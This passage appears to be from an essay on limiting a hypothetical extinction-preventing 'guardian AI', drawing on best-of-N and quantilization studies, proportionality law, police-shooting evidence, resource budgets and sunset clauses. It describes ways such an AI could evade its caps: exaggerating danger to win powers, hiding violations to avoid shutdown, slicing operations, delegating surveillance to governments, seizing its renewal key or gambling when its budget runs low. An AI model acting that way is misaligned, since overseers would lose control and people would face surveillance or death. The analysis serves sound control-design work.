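Huang and colleagues designed another rule with this property, which drops all answers that score below a calculated cut-off and makes the others more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it. A setting called β controls the strength of selection. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely, however many answers the system draws. The researchers proved that the rule comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method could have, given the reward model's average error, and that this guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows.

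In the main comparison, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, generated up to 8,192 answers to each question, and four reward models of different sizes scored them. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made accuracy on GSM8K about 5.6% worse than the model's ordinary answers, while the softer rule made it about 0.9% better. With the two largest, both rules improved accuracy by 12 to 13%. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the softer rule did better in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The quality of the scoring affected accuracy more than the choice between the two rules.

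Khalaf and colleagues tested a version of best-of-N that picks among the N answers at random, favouring higher scores to an adjustable degree. They used one reward model as the standard of true quality and trained much smaller ones to predict its preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong. When too much selection lowered quality, the adjustable version could reach peak quality and avoid the decline. When a small reward model disagreed with the standard from the start, the best setting was no selection.

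None of these rules improves the model's original answers. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) proved in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that staying close to the model's original behaviour limits how much selection can amplify unsafe answers that a safety filter misses, but cannot remove those answers.

### Stopping at the first good answer

A language model system could also work like Simon's house seller, generating answers one at a time and returning the first whose score reaches a set level.

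This satisficer is equivalent to a quantilizer. It draws at random from the model's answers that reach the level, so q is the share of answers that do. If one answer in ten reaches the level, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the model alone. Benjamin Kolb's research proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* uses this equivalence to adapt quantilization to reinforcement learning.

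However, the builders choose only the level, and q depends on how hard the task is. If only one answer in 10,000 to a harder question was good enough, the same rule could make an answer 10,000 times as likely. Limiting the number of tries would prevent this. If the system stopped after 100 draws and handed the question to a person, it could make no answer more than 100 times as likely, whatever the level. People would also see when a task was too hard for it.

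Kolb also identifies a complication when luck affects the outcome. Suppose one in ten reckless raids on a laboratory goes perfectly by luck. If the guardian copies the actions that turned out well, it will copy those raids, and most of its own will go badly. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this by ranking each action by its expected result. Kolb proposed testing quantilization on games with deliberate loopholes and on small language models, but the proposal contains no results.

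In all these cases, somebody else ends the task once the system returns an answer. A guardian would have to keep deciding for itself whether it had done enough. An agent that returns the first sufficient answer to a maths question might still keep adding safety measures if left in charge of a continuing risk.

### What carries over to a guardian

The limit of N times follows from arithmetic, so it would apply to a guardian of any intelligence, as long as the guardian chose from N independent draws and couldn't alter their source. But the best value of N depends on the errors in the particular score used.

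The researchers could find the best setting because they knew the right answers. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with their own rule at its best β, and Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method requires a sample of true quality scores. To tune a guardian the same way, its builders would need to know how much hidden harm a sample of its plans would do. People could judge some of that harm afterwards, but the sample would probably miss the rare disasters that matter most, as would a short record of past interventions.

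Mistakes in these tests also do little harm, because a small language model that draws 8,192 answers to a maths question can at worst return a wrong one. A far more capable model's draws might include a workable plan for seizing power. If one in 10,000 of its plans were disastrous and those plans scored highest, best-of-8,192 would return one of them 56% of the time.

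## Do rules of minimum force and proportionality limit intervention?

Police officers and soldiers are a closer comparison for a guardian AI than a program that answers maths questions, because they are allowed to do serious harm to prevent something worse. The harm must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would work, and proportionate, meaning that it isn't excessive for the good it is meant to achieve.

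An act can pass one of these tests and fail the other, though people often confuse them. Shooting a shoplifter may be necessary to catch him, but it is disproportionate. Shooting a gunman who is about to kill a hostage is proportionate, but it is unnecessary if he would drop his weapon at a shout.

### The tests in law

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) set a necessity test, under which police may use force only if other means "remain ineffective or without any promise of achieving the intended result". Any force must be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to their legitimate objective. Police may use guns only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

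In war, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The lawyers Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck count this rule as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. The Protocol also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats these as separate conditions, so incidental harm to civilians is lawful only if the attacker meets both. Suppose an army could bomb a munitions factory at noon or, just as effectively, at night, when the workers are at home. Bombing it at noon would be unlawful even if the factory was important enough to make the deaths proportionate.

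Human-rights courts apply the tests in stages. Lord Reed gave a well-known version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a British case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. A judge first asks whether the government's objective is important enough to justify limiting a right, and whether the measure would help achieve it. The judge then applies the necessity test, asking whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective. Only if the measure passes this test does the judge weigh its benefits against the harm to people's rights.

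### Proportionality counted in lives

In the four-level example, moving from level 3 to level 4 averts 72,000 expected deaths a year. If people resisted this step and the guardian had to kill 50,000 of them a year to keep everyone under surveillance, the step would still save a net 22,000 expected lives a year.

With 8 billion lives at stake, tiny reductions in extinction risk can outweigh terrible acts. Lowering the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million averts 8,000 expected deaths, so under a proportionality rule it would justify killing 7,000 innocent people. If the guardian also counted 10 trillion possible future people, a reduction of one in a billion would be worth 10,000 lives. Nobody could check whether the guardian had estimated such a small change correctly.

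The law of war partly avoids this problem by restricting which benefits count. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, "concrete and direct" means that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close. An attacker should disregard advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. A guardian under this rule probably could not count the benefit of moving from level 3 to level 4, which lowers the yearly risk by 9 in a million.

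But the same rule might prevent the guardian from doing much of its job. A single laboratory inspection barely reduces the chance of a pandemic, and the benefit comes from thousands of inspections over many years. If the guardian is allowed to add up those small benefits, it can also add up the small benefits of watching everyone. The builders would have to decide which measures it can judge together, and their decision could determine whether the rule permits a given measure.

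Another approach is to compare what each person gains with what each person loses. The step from level 3 to level 4 lowers each person's yearly chance of dying by 9 in a million, about a third of the chance of dying on Britain's roads. Some people would accept constant surveillance for that, but many wouldn't. The killings in the example are plainly disproportionate on this comparison, because 50,000 people would each lose their life while nobody else would gain more than this small reduction in risk.

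A defender of the guardian could reply that if the pandemic happens, each of its 8 billion victims also loses everything. That is a good reason to give extinction great weight, but it doesn't show that a slightly lower chance of extinction justifies killings that are certain to happen. The disagreement is over whether to multiply the size of a harm by its probability before comparing it with other people's losses. The legal texts don't settle this, because they were written with threats to identifiable people and attacks on particular targets in mind.

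### The mildest sufficient measure

Necessity appears to be a firmer limit. It stops a satisficer from picking an extreme plan when a modest one would do, as does the instruction to take the least burdensome action that meets the threshold.

Under a rule of minimum force, the threshold still determines which measures are sufficient, and a stricter threshold makes harsher measures necessary. If the objective is to make the risk as low as possible, every milder measure falls short of it, so even level 4 counts as "necessary". Only proportionality could then stop the guardian, and it would rarely do so if harms and benefits were counted in expected lives.

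Whether a measure is necessary also depends on the alternatives available. Under the UN principles, governments should give police a broad range of equipment, including non-lethal weapons and shields, so that officers need guns less often. A guardian would create many of its own options. If it spent ten years building cameras and none developing vaccines, it might truthfully report that surveillance was the only measure that worked. A necessity rule for a guardian should therefore include a duty to develop milder measures before it needs them.

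Police can often try a milder option first and escalate if it fails, as when an officer shouts before shooting. A guardian AI can't test a weak quarantine against an extinction-level virus and tighten it afterwards. The UN principles let police skip means that show no promise. A cautious guardian might apply this exception to nearly every mild measure, because a measure that will probably work isn't good enough when failure is permanent.

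The imminence requirement for firearms might limit a guardian more than minimum force or proportionality would. Under a similar rule, the guardian could send armed robots into a laboratory only when someone was about to release a virus. It couldn't raid a student's home because he might build a weapon in five years. The drawback is that some attacks might give no warning, particularly if someone could make and release a virus on the same day.

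None of these rules clearly prohibits mass surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. It found Britain's system unlawful because of weak safeguards, including the lack of independent authorisation. A guardian at level 4 would go far beyond the surveillance the court considered, but its lawyers could cite the case as a precedent.

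### How far back should a judge look?

The verdict on a use of force can depend on which facts the judge considers. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and had him stopped, and Graham was injured while officers restrained him. The US Supreme Court ruled that judges must take the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene and allow for split-second decisions. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, a training text for US law enforcement, explains that facts learned later don't count for either side. It didn't matter that nothing had happened in the shop, nor would it have mattered if Graham had turned out to have a violent criminal record.

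*Graham* left open how far back judges should look. In 2016, Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls on a rental car. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots. Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix because he could reasonably have feared for his life during them. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and held that the inquiry "has no time limit". The Court did not decide whether creating the danger himself, for example by jumping onto the car, should count against an officer.

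In *Barnes v. Felix*, Higginbotham (2025), writing for the appeal court, considered the whole traffic stop and again found the shooting reasonable, because Barnes might have injured Felix with the car or started a dangerous chase. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the lawyers for Barnes's mother objected that the same judge had written in 2024 that a full view of the events would have led him to find a violation (Fomby and Fomby, 2026). In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear the second appeal. A test that let one judge reach opposite conclusions about the same shooting would be a weak constraint on a guardian AI that applied it to itself.

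In another case, judging the shots separately did change the outcome. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court says ex-LAPD officer may be sued for excessive force* (2026), an officer fired six shots in six seconds at Daniel Hernandez, who was walking towards her with a blade. The judges agreed she had reason to fire the first four. An appeal court held, by six votes to five, that a jury could find the last two excessive, because Hernandez had fallen and she had paused for a second before firing them. In June the Supreme Court refused to block the lawsuit.

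The European Court of Human Rights has also examined how officials planned an operation. *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three IRA members whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest and did not find that the shots themselves violated the right to life. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated that right through its planning of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border, and had given the soldiers guesses as if they were facts.

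A guardian's conduct would need this longer kind of review. Suppose the guardian has spent ten years building cameras instead of developing vaccines, and an outbreak begins that only sealing off a city can contain. The closure is necessary given the situation that day, but the guardian could have avoided the need for it during those ten years. The same applies to a guardian whose checkpoints cause the riot that it then uses to justify armed police.

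The review would sometimes need to be narrower as well, because a guardian might have good reason to watch a suspect on Monday and none by Thursday. Similarly, the officer in Los Angeles had a reason for her fourth shot but perhaps not for her fifth. The allowance for split-second decisions makes little sense for a machine that can consider thousands of plans in the time an officer takes to draw a gun. Judging a guardian only by what it knew would also reward it for not looking, so reviewers should ask what it ought to have found out.

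### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that even the ban on deliberately killing civilians has an exception, which he called "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and extreme in kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. Walzer thought Britain may have met both conditions when it began bombing German cities, because it faced a Nazi victory and had no other effective weapon. He also thought that leaders who use the exception do wrong and bear guilt for it, even when they must act.

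Walzer did not defend the later bombing. By 1942 Britain had powerful allies and other ways of fighting, but most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that. So his main example is also evidence that an emergency measure can outlast the emergency. Britain had built the bombers and trained the crews, and its leaders kept using them.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that the exception is too vague and too generous to states. If a political community may kill innocent people to save itself, it is hard to see why other groups facing destruction, including those that use terrorism, may not do the same. Leaders also tend to see their own crises as supreme. Coady concluded that having no exception is better, even though some cases would then be tragic.

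Human extinction always meets Walzer's condition about the kind of danger, so only the requirement that the danger be imminent would restrain a guardian. If its builders allowed emergency powers whenever the chance of a pandemic in the next month reached 1 in 100, the guardian would estimate that chance, and it would gain the powers if it mistook a 1 in 200 chance for 1 in 100. An outside body could make the decision instead, with the powers expiring after 30 days, but that body would probably depend on the guardian's evidence.

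The UN principles allow no such exception. Governments may not invoke political instability "or any other public emergency" to justify departing from them. This ban is easier to accept for police than for a guardian, because the principles already allow an officer to kill when that is the only way to save a life.

### Acts barred whatever the stakes

Some philosophers hold that certain acts are wrong whatever they would prevent. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that someone who treats the judicial execution of an innocent person as an open question "shows a corrupt mind". The UN Convention against Torture (1984) bans torture even in war or any other emergency. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere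 objects, even if they had only minutes to live.

One practical argument for an absolute ban is that an official who is allowed to weigh each case will find reasons to make an exception, especially when frightened. A guardian might not be frightened, but it would be very good at finding reasons for exceptions. But keeping the ban could mean letting everyone die. The legal philosopher Michael Moore therefore defended a compromise in which a ban holds until the consequences of keeping it become bad enough.

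That compromise fails if the guardian counts expected lives. Suppose the ban on killing innocent people lapses when keeping it would lead to 1,000 deaths. Lowering the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives, so the ban would almost never apply. If the exception instead required near certainty that at least 1,000 people would otherwise die, the guardian could seldom use it. The builders would then have to accept that the guardian would leave a 10% chance of extinction in place if the only way to remove it were to kill an innocent person.

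Bans on killing and torture would do little to prevent mission creep. A guardian can watch 8 billion people without killing or torturing anyone, and linking one more database is not what people usually mean by an absolutely forbidden act. To stop this, a ban would have to cover surveillance itself.

### Do the rules restrain police?

The best-known early evidence comes from James Fyfe, a New York police lieutenant who became a criminologist. In August 1972 the city's police department restricted when officers could shoot, including at people who were running away, and set up a board to review every shot. Fyfe (1979) compared reports from 1971 to 1975, before and after the change. The number of officers who fired their guns in an average week fell by about 30%, from roughly 18 to 13. Fewer officers were killed or injured too, so the stricter rules do not seem to have left them defenceless.

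Fyfe didn't compare New York with a similar city that lacked the new policy, so other changes in New York could explain part of the fall. Because the rules and the review board took effect at the same time, his study can't show which mattered more.

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the person is dangerous. Abraham Tennenbaum (1994) estimated that killings by police fell by about 16% afterwards, or roughly 60 deaths a year. They fell by about 24% in states whose laws had allowed what the court now prohibited, and by about 13% in states whose laws already complied. The larger fall in the first group suggests that the ruling had an effect. The fall in the second group may reflect publicity, fear of lawsuits, or changes unrelated to the case.

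Later comparisons between cities are less conclusive. In 2016 Samuel Sinyangwe of Campaign Zero, a group opposed to police violence, compared eight kinds of restriction on police use of force in 91 large American cities. Each additional restriction was associated with about 15% fewer killings by police. But cities that adopt strict policies may differ in other ways, such as in their leaders or officer training. Jay Jennings and Meghan Rubado (2017) studied a much larger group of police agencies and found that only one of the policies they examined was clearly associated with fewer deaths from police gunfire. That policy required officers to file a report whenever they pointed a gun at someone, even if they didn't fire.

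That result fits the New York evidence, since officers in both places had to account for what they did. Michael White (2001) studied police shootings in Philadelphia and concluded that the attitudes of a department's leaders can outweigh its written policy. Vague rules may even make things worse. According to the ABA Journal's *Doctrine protecting officers for split-second decisions is blamed for more police killings*, many criminologists partly blame the *Graham* standard for the number of people American police kill, though this is their opinion, not a measured effect.

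Together, the studies make it likely that specific rules with mandatory reporting reduce shootings, perhaps by a sixth to a third. That is a great improvement for a police department, but it would be much less reassuring for a guardian AI, because a single violation could affect everyone.

### Review, punishment and visible victims

Few of the conditions that make these rules work for police would hold for a guardian. The UN principles call for independent review of serious cases, and a police shooting leaves evidence for the reviewers, such as a body, bullet holes and often a video. A guardian could keep even better records, and outsiders could store them where it can't alter them. The records would show what the guardian did, but not whether it was necessary. Over a century, the chance of a pandemic is 0.1% at level 3 and 0.01% at level 4, so reviewers would almost certainly see no pandemic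 at either level. They couldn't tell from the absence of a pandemic whether the guardian had needed to watch the other 7.2 billion people.

Punishing a guardian for breaking the rules is harder still. An officer who breaks them can lose a job or go to prison, and the UN principles require governments to treat abusive force as a crime. The natural penalty for a guardian is to switch it off or reduce its powers. But if the yearly risk without a guardian is 1 in 100, switching it off means 80 million expected deaths a year. A guardian that counts only those deaths has a strong reason to hide its violations, and overseers who believe the figure have a strong reason to forgive them.

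The rules also depend on victims knowing what happened to them. Barnes's mother could sue because she knew an officer had shot her son. People under secret surveillance usually can't show that anyone is watching them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't prove that the government would intercept their messages. At level 4 everyone would know they were being watched, but the harm to each person might seem too small to be worth a lawsuit.

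Human institutions have another safeguard that a guardian would lack. Under the UN principles, governments may not punish officers for refusing an order to use force that would violate the rules, and officers can't excuse their actions by citing an order they knew to be manifestly unlawful. A chief who wants to shoot protesters therefore needs many people to agree. A guardian would need no one's agreement, because its robots would all follow the same instructions.

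Some of these conditions could apply instead to the people who build and oversee the guardian. Under the UN principles, senior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, about unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop it. A similar law could make builders and overseers liable for a guardian's excesses, since the threat of prison can deter people even if it can't deter a guardian. It could also provide for independent inspectors and let anyone complain without first proving that the guardian had watched them. But the law could fairly punish builders and overseers only for what they had the power to prevent, so it would require them to keep the ability to overrule the guardian.

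## Is it safer to limit what a guardian may use than what it must achieve?

A means budget sets a fixed limit on what a guardian AI may use or do, but doesn't specify what result it must achieve. People can then check whether the guardian stayed within the limit without having to judge whether its actions were necessary. For example, after a century without a pandemic, anyone with access to the cameras can count how many people the guardian watched, but nobody can tell whether it needed to watch 800 million.

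### A ceiling on risk or a ceiling on control

Let R(a) be the residual risk after action a, and M(a) the number of people that action monitors. Under the mildest outcome cap, the guardian takes the least burdensome action that meets a threshold T:

make M(a) as small as possible, subject to R(a) ≤ T

With a means budget B, it lowers the risk as far as the budget allows:

make R(a) as small as possible, subject to M(a) ≤ B

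A guardian that must keep risk below a threshold can use any amount of monitoring to do so. A budget limits the monitoring, but then nothing limits the risk that remains. Machine-learning researchers call the budget version a constrained problem. Turner notes that designers often specify the constraints in advance.

The table applies both rules to the four-level example, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year and a budget of 0.1% of people monitored. In each row, the danger changes by the same factor at every level of control.

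| Danger | People monitored under the threshold | Yearly risk under the threshold | People monitored under the budget | Yearly risk under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the original | 80,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Original | 8 million | 1 in 10,000 | 8 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 times | 800 million | 1 in 10,000 | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 times | 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 8 million | 1 in 100 |

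If the danger grows tenfold, 792 million fewer people are watched under the budget, but there are 7.2 million more expected deaths a year.

The guardian may also wrongly believe that the danger has grown tenfold. The threshold would then make it watch 792 million people for a degree of safety that its builders had decided not to require. But if the danger really has grown tenfold, the budget exposes everyone to ten times the risk the builders meant to allow.

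The best argument for a budget on what the guardian may use is that the guardian can't enlarge it by changing its beliefs. A guardian that must meet a safety threshold gains power whenever its estimate of the danger rises, whether through evidence, error or deception. The best argument against a budget is that extinction is irreversible, whereas people could later dismantle a surveillance system. That argument is weaker if total surveillance might also become permanent.

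### What to put in the budget

Builders could limit several resources, and each limit needs careful wording.

| Resource | Possible limit | What the guardian could still do |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 8 million at a time | Watch a different 8 million each day, and cover everyone in 1,000 days |
| Computing power | One data centre | Send the work to other people's computers |
| Territory | Laboratories and ports | Buy the phone records of people who live elsewhere |
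| Kinds of force | Locks and barriers, but no weapons | Seal off a city until its food runs out |
| Duration | 30 days for each closure | Reopen for an hour and close again |

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) describes how a program can keep to a limit over many decisions. The program starts with a fixed allowance, subtracts what each intervention uses, and rules out any intervention that would use more than what remains. Doing nothing uses none of the allowance, so the program always has a permitted option. A guardian's builders would have to define "doing nothing" as switching the cameras off, because cameras left alone keep monitoring people.

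An absolute ban is a budget of zero. It needs no running total, and one proven violation is enough to show that the guardian broke it. Bans that cover only what the guardian does, and not what it fails to prevent, can't conflict, because the guardian can obey them all by doing nothing. Bans work well for methods the guardian should never need. They are also a good way to protect the other limits, for instance by forbidding the guardian to touch the meters that record its use of resources or to build an AI without the same caps. They work poorly for monitoring, because a guardian forbidden to monitor anyone can do very little.

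### Weitzman's comparison

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) analyzes when it is better to fix a quantity and when to set a price. In his model, a planner wants a producer to make the right amount of a good but is unsure of the producer's costs. The planner can order a fixed quantity, or set a price and let the producer decide how much to make. If the planner knew everything, both methods would give the same result.

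For a guardian, the good is privacy, and its cost is the danger from people whom nobody watches. A budget fixes the quantity. A price is a charge for each person monitored, such as the fraction of a death that builders might write into a utility function. Weitzman's comparison is therefore between a budget and a charge. (A threshold also fixes a quantity, but the quantity is safety.)

He calculated the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity as:

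Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the quantity grows. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because marginal benefit falls. The fixed quantity is better when Δ is negative, which happens when marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises.

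To see why, suppose the value of monitoring another million people falls by 1 unit for each million the guardian already monitors, so that C″ is 1. A new threat raises that value by 10 units. Under a fixed charge, the guardian will monitor another 10 million people before the value drops back to the charge. This extra monitoring yields 50 units of safety beyond the charge for it. If the harm from monitoring another million rises by half a unit with each million, the extra harm beyond the charge is 25 units, so the charge is better than the budget by 25 units. If the harm rises by 3 units with each million, the extra harm is 150 units, and the budget is better by 100.

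The charge does far worse if the value of monitoring hardly falls as monitoring spreads. With C″ at 0.1, the same threat makes the guardian monitor 100 million more people, and the loss grows from 100 units to 14,500. Similarly, at the upper levels of the four-level example, pricing a year of monitoring at £5 instead of £200 moved the guardian from monitoring 800 million people to monitoring 8 billion. Weitzman concluded that fixed quantities are often the more conservative choice because they avoid very bad planning mistakes.

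Weitzman's reasoning favours fixing whichever quantity has a point where a small change does great harm. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the risk, so no level of risk is such a point. Surveillance may have one, where nobody can organise unobserved any more, and a budget could keep the guardian from reaching it. But two of Weitzman's own examples are an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights and a defence just strong enough to stop an attack. In both, falling slightly short of the protection needed does great harm, which is an argument for a threshold.

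In a crisis, the danger may also rise just as frightened governments become more likely to misuse what the guardian collects. Weitzman found that when costs and benefits rise together, the case for a fixed quantity is stronger, because a price makes the producer cut back when the good is most valuable.

His analysis assumes that the producer obeys the planner's orders, and it matters less if the planner can revise them constantly. He also notes that producers have a reason to distort what they tell the planner beforehand, whichever method the planner uses. A guardian that would benefit from a bigger budget has the same reason to exaggerate the danger before its builders set the budget.

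The builders must also decide whether the guardian may exchange one allowance for another, such as unused surveillance for more armed robots. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's model, finds that separate fixed limits can be better than tradable ones when the goods aren't perfect substitutes. If the benefits of limiting each good are independent, trading is never the best method. Privacy and safety from armed robots are hardly substitutes, so separate limits seem wiser.

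### Ways round a budget

The number of people a guardian monitors is a poor measure of its power when the guardian chooses the people. A guardian allowed to monitor 8 million people could watch every national legislator, general and senior judge in the world, and could use this to steer governments while staying at level 2.

Builders could limit the guardian's effects instead. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) suggests describing the world with a huge number of varied measurements and permitting only actions that barely change them. This seems to rule out useful work, including preventing an extinction, which is about as large an effect as an action can have. The paper therefore proposes exceptions for specific effects, since designers can describe the result they want more clearly than every result they want to avoid. Turner discusses another measure, which penalizes an agent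 for changing its ability to pursue randomly generated goals. Watching every legislator would help a guardian with almost any goal, so it would count as a large change. This penalty reduced side effects in small simulated worlds, but a guardian's builders would need to measure changes in that ability in the real world.

The guardian could also pass its work to others. If it persuades fifty governments to watch their own citizens, its own cameras still cover only 8 million people. The builders could count every person whose data reaches the guardian, whoever collected it, and count the use of any helper toward the same limit. They would still miss a government that keeps the data to itself and acts on the guardian's advice.

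An incomplete list of resources is easier to deal with than an incomplete list of penalties. The builders can set the allowance for every unlisted resource to zero, so forgetting one makes the guardian weaker instead of freer. But the guardian then can't use a new kind of vaccine or sensor until people approve it.

Running low on budget can encourage an agent to be reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an agent that must stop when its budget is gone, and so has "limited liability", because it never experiences a loss larger than what it has left. Suppose a guardian is allowed 1,000 wrongful detentions a year, and its operators switch it off until January once it has used them up. With 10 left, it considers a mass arrest that has a one in ten chance of wrongly detaining 100,000 people. The arrest would wrongly detain 10,000 people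 on average, but the guardian can lose only the 10 detentions left in its allowance. The builders can prevent this by deducting the worst harm each action could plausibly do from the allowance before the guardian acts.

All these replies depend on an honest count, so someone other than the guardian should keep it. Section 702, an American law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, shows why. The collection also sweeps up messages from Americans, which the FBI may search if it keeps the required records. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describes press reports that in March 2026 a court objected to search filters that let analysts reach such messages without those records. Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance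 at 98.9%. An opinion piece, Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that agencies could leave unlogged searches out of both the audits and the annual count. So the compliance figure may be accurate for logged searches but not account for the others.

Phone companies could count a guardian's requests for data, and power companies could meter the electricity its computers use, so neither would have to trust the guardian's own figures.

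### Two years for an army, sixty days for a war

People have long set budgets for their protectors. The US Constitution lets Congress raise an army but not fund it for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that this would force Congress to reconsider regularly whether to keep an army. Congress has always kept one, but the limit does give Congress leverage. In 1877 the two chambers disagreed about the use of troops to support Republican governments in the South, and Congress adjourned without funding the army. Soldiers served for months without pay until a special session restored the money. In 1904 the government's lawyers narrowed the limit by concluding that it didn't cover the weapons an army uses.

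Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must end their use within 60 days of that deadline unless Congress authorizes it. The president can add up to 30 days to withdraw troops safely. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) lists administrations from Reagan's to Biden's that used legal arguments to avoid the time limit. Obama's held that limited, low-risk air operations were not "hostilities". Others treated a long campaign as separate incidents, each with its own 60 days, which one critic calls "salami slicing".

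The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested the limit again. The time ran out on 1 May, and that day President Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. But the US navy was blockading Iran's ports and, as Anderson points out, had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship on 19 April. CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* reports that the president notified Congress in July that the fighting had resumed. On the administration's theory, that would start another 60 days.

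Then, in June, both chambers of Congress directed the president to withdraw from the war. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) describes this as a first since the law's adoption. Trump ignored them, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. In November the Senate rejected a similar measure 51 to 48, which Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* counts as the 21st vote on the war. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that Democrats were now looking at the next spending bill, where Congress could use its older power over money.

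Anderson thinks the 60-day limit has some effect. Presidents adjust the pace and scope of their operations so that they can claim to obey it, and they still face some risk of lawsuits and need Congress more as a war goes on. But past lawsuits over the limit failed before any judge decided whether a president had broken it. A limit on a guardian's "emergency operations" would invite the same arguments about when one operation ends and the next begins, and the guardian would argue its case better than any lawyer.

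### Powers that expire

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. They end a power on a set date unless someone renews it, so doing nothing restores the old position.

| Power | When it would end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergency over Iran (1979) | After a year, unless the president renewed it | Presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades |
| Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act (2001) | At the end of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and its power to collect business records lapsed in 2020 |
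| French state of emergency (2015) | After 12 days, unless parliament extended it | Parliament extended it six times, then moved similar powers into ordinary law before it ended in 2017 |
| Temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act (2020) | After two years | Most expired on time or earlier |

The Iran emergency has lasted longest, and the person who holds its powers also renews them. When a legislature decides whether to renew powers, some end, though often only after officials have stopped needing them or found a substitute.

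Section 702, a US surveillance law, shows how a fallback can weaken a deadline. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* recounts that Congress had regularly renewed the law since 2008, until it missed a deadline on 12 June 2026. Collection continued because an earlier Congress had provided that a court's yearly approval would stay in force if the law expired, and the current approval runs until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection. He still wanted Congress to act soon, in case internet companies stopped cooperating.

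A guardian's builders would face the same choice. They could make its sensors depend on a digital key that outsiders must renew every month. If the yearly risk without a guardian is 1 in 100, a month with every sensor off would mean about 6.7 million expected deaths, and few legislators would dare let the key expire. If an expired key instead dropped the guardian from level 2 to level 1, the month would mean about 600,000 more expected deaths than staying at level 2. Legislators could then more credibly refuse to renew the key, but the guardian would keep some of its powers without anyone's consent. The key also works only if the guardian can't seize it.

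### Combining the caps

A threshold, a sampling rule and a budget fail in different circumstances, so a guardian could have all three.

| Failure | Cap that helps most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding measures when the risk is already acceptable | Threshold | Doubts about the estimate of risk |
| Choosing a plan that people would find bizarre | Sampling rule | Harms that people often do themselves |
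| Taking more control whenever the danger rises | Budget | The danger that remains |
| Reaching total control through many small steps | Budget on the running total | Steps that use no listed resource |
| Building a helper without caps | Ban, with helpers charged to the budget | Helpers that nobody recognises as helpers |

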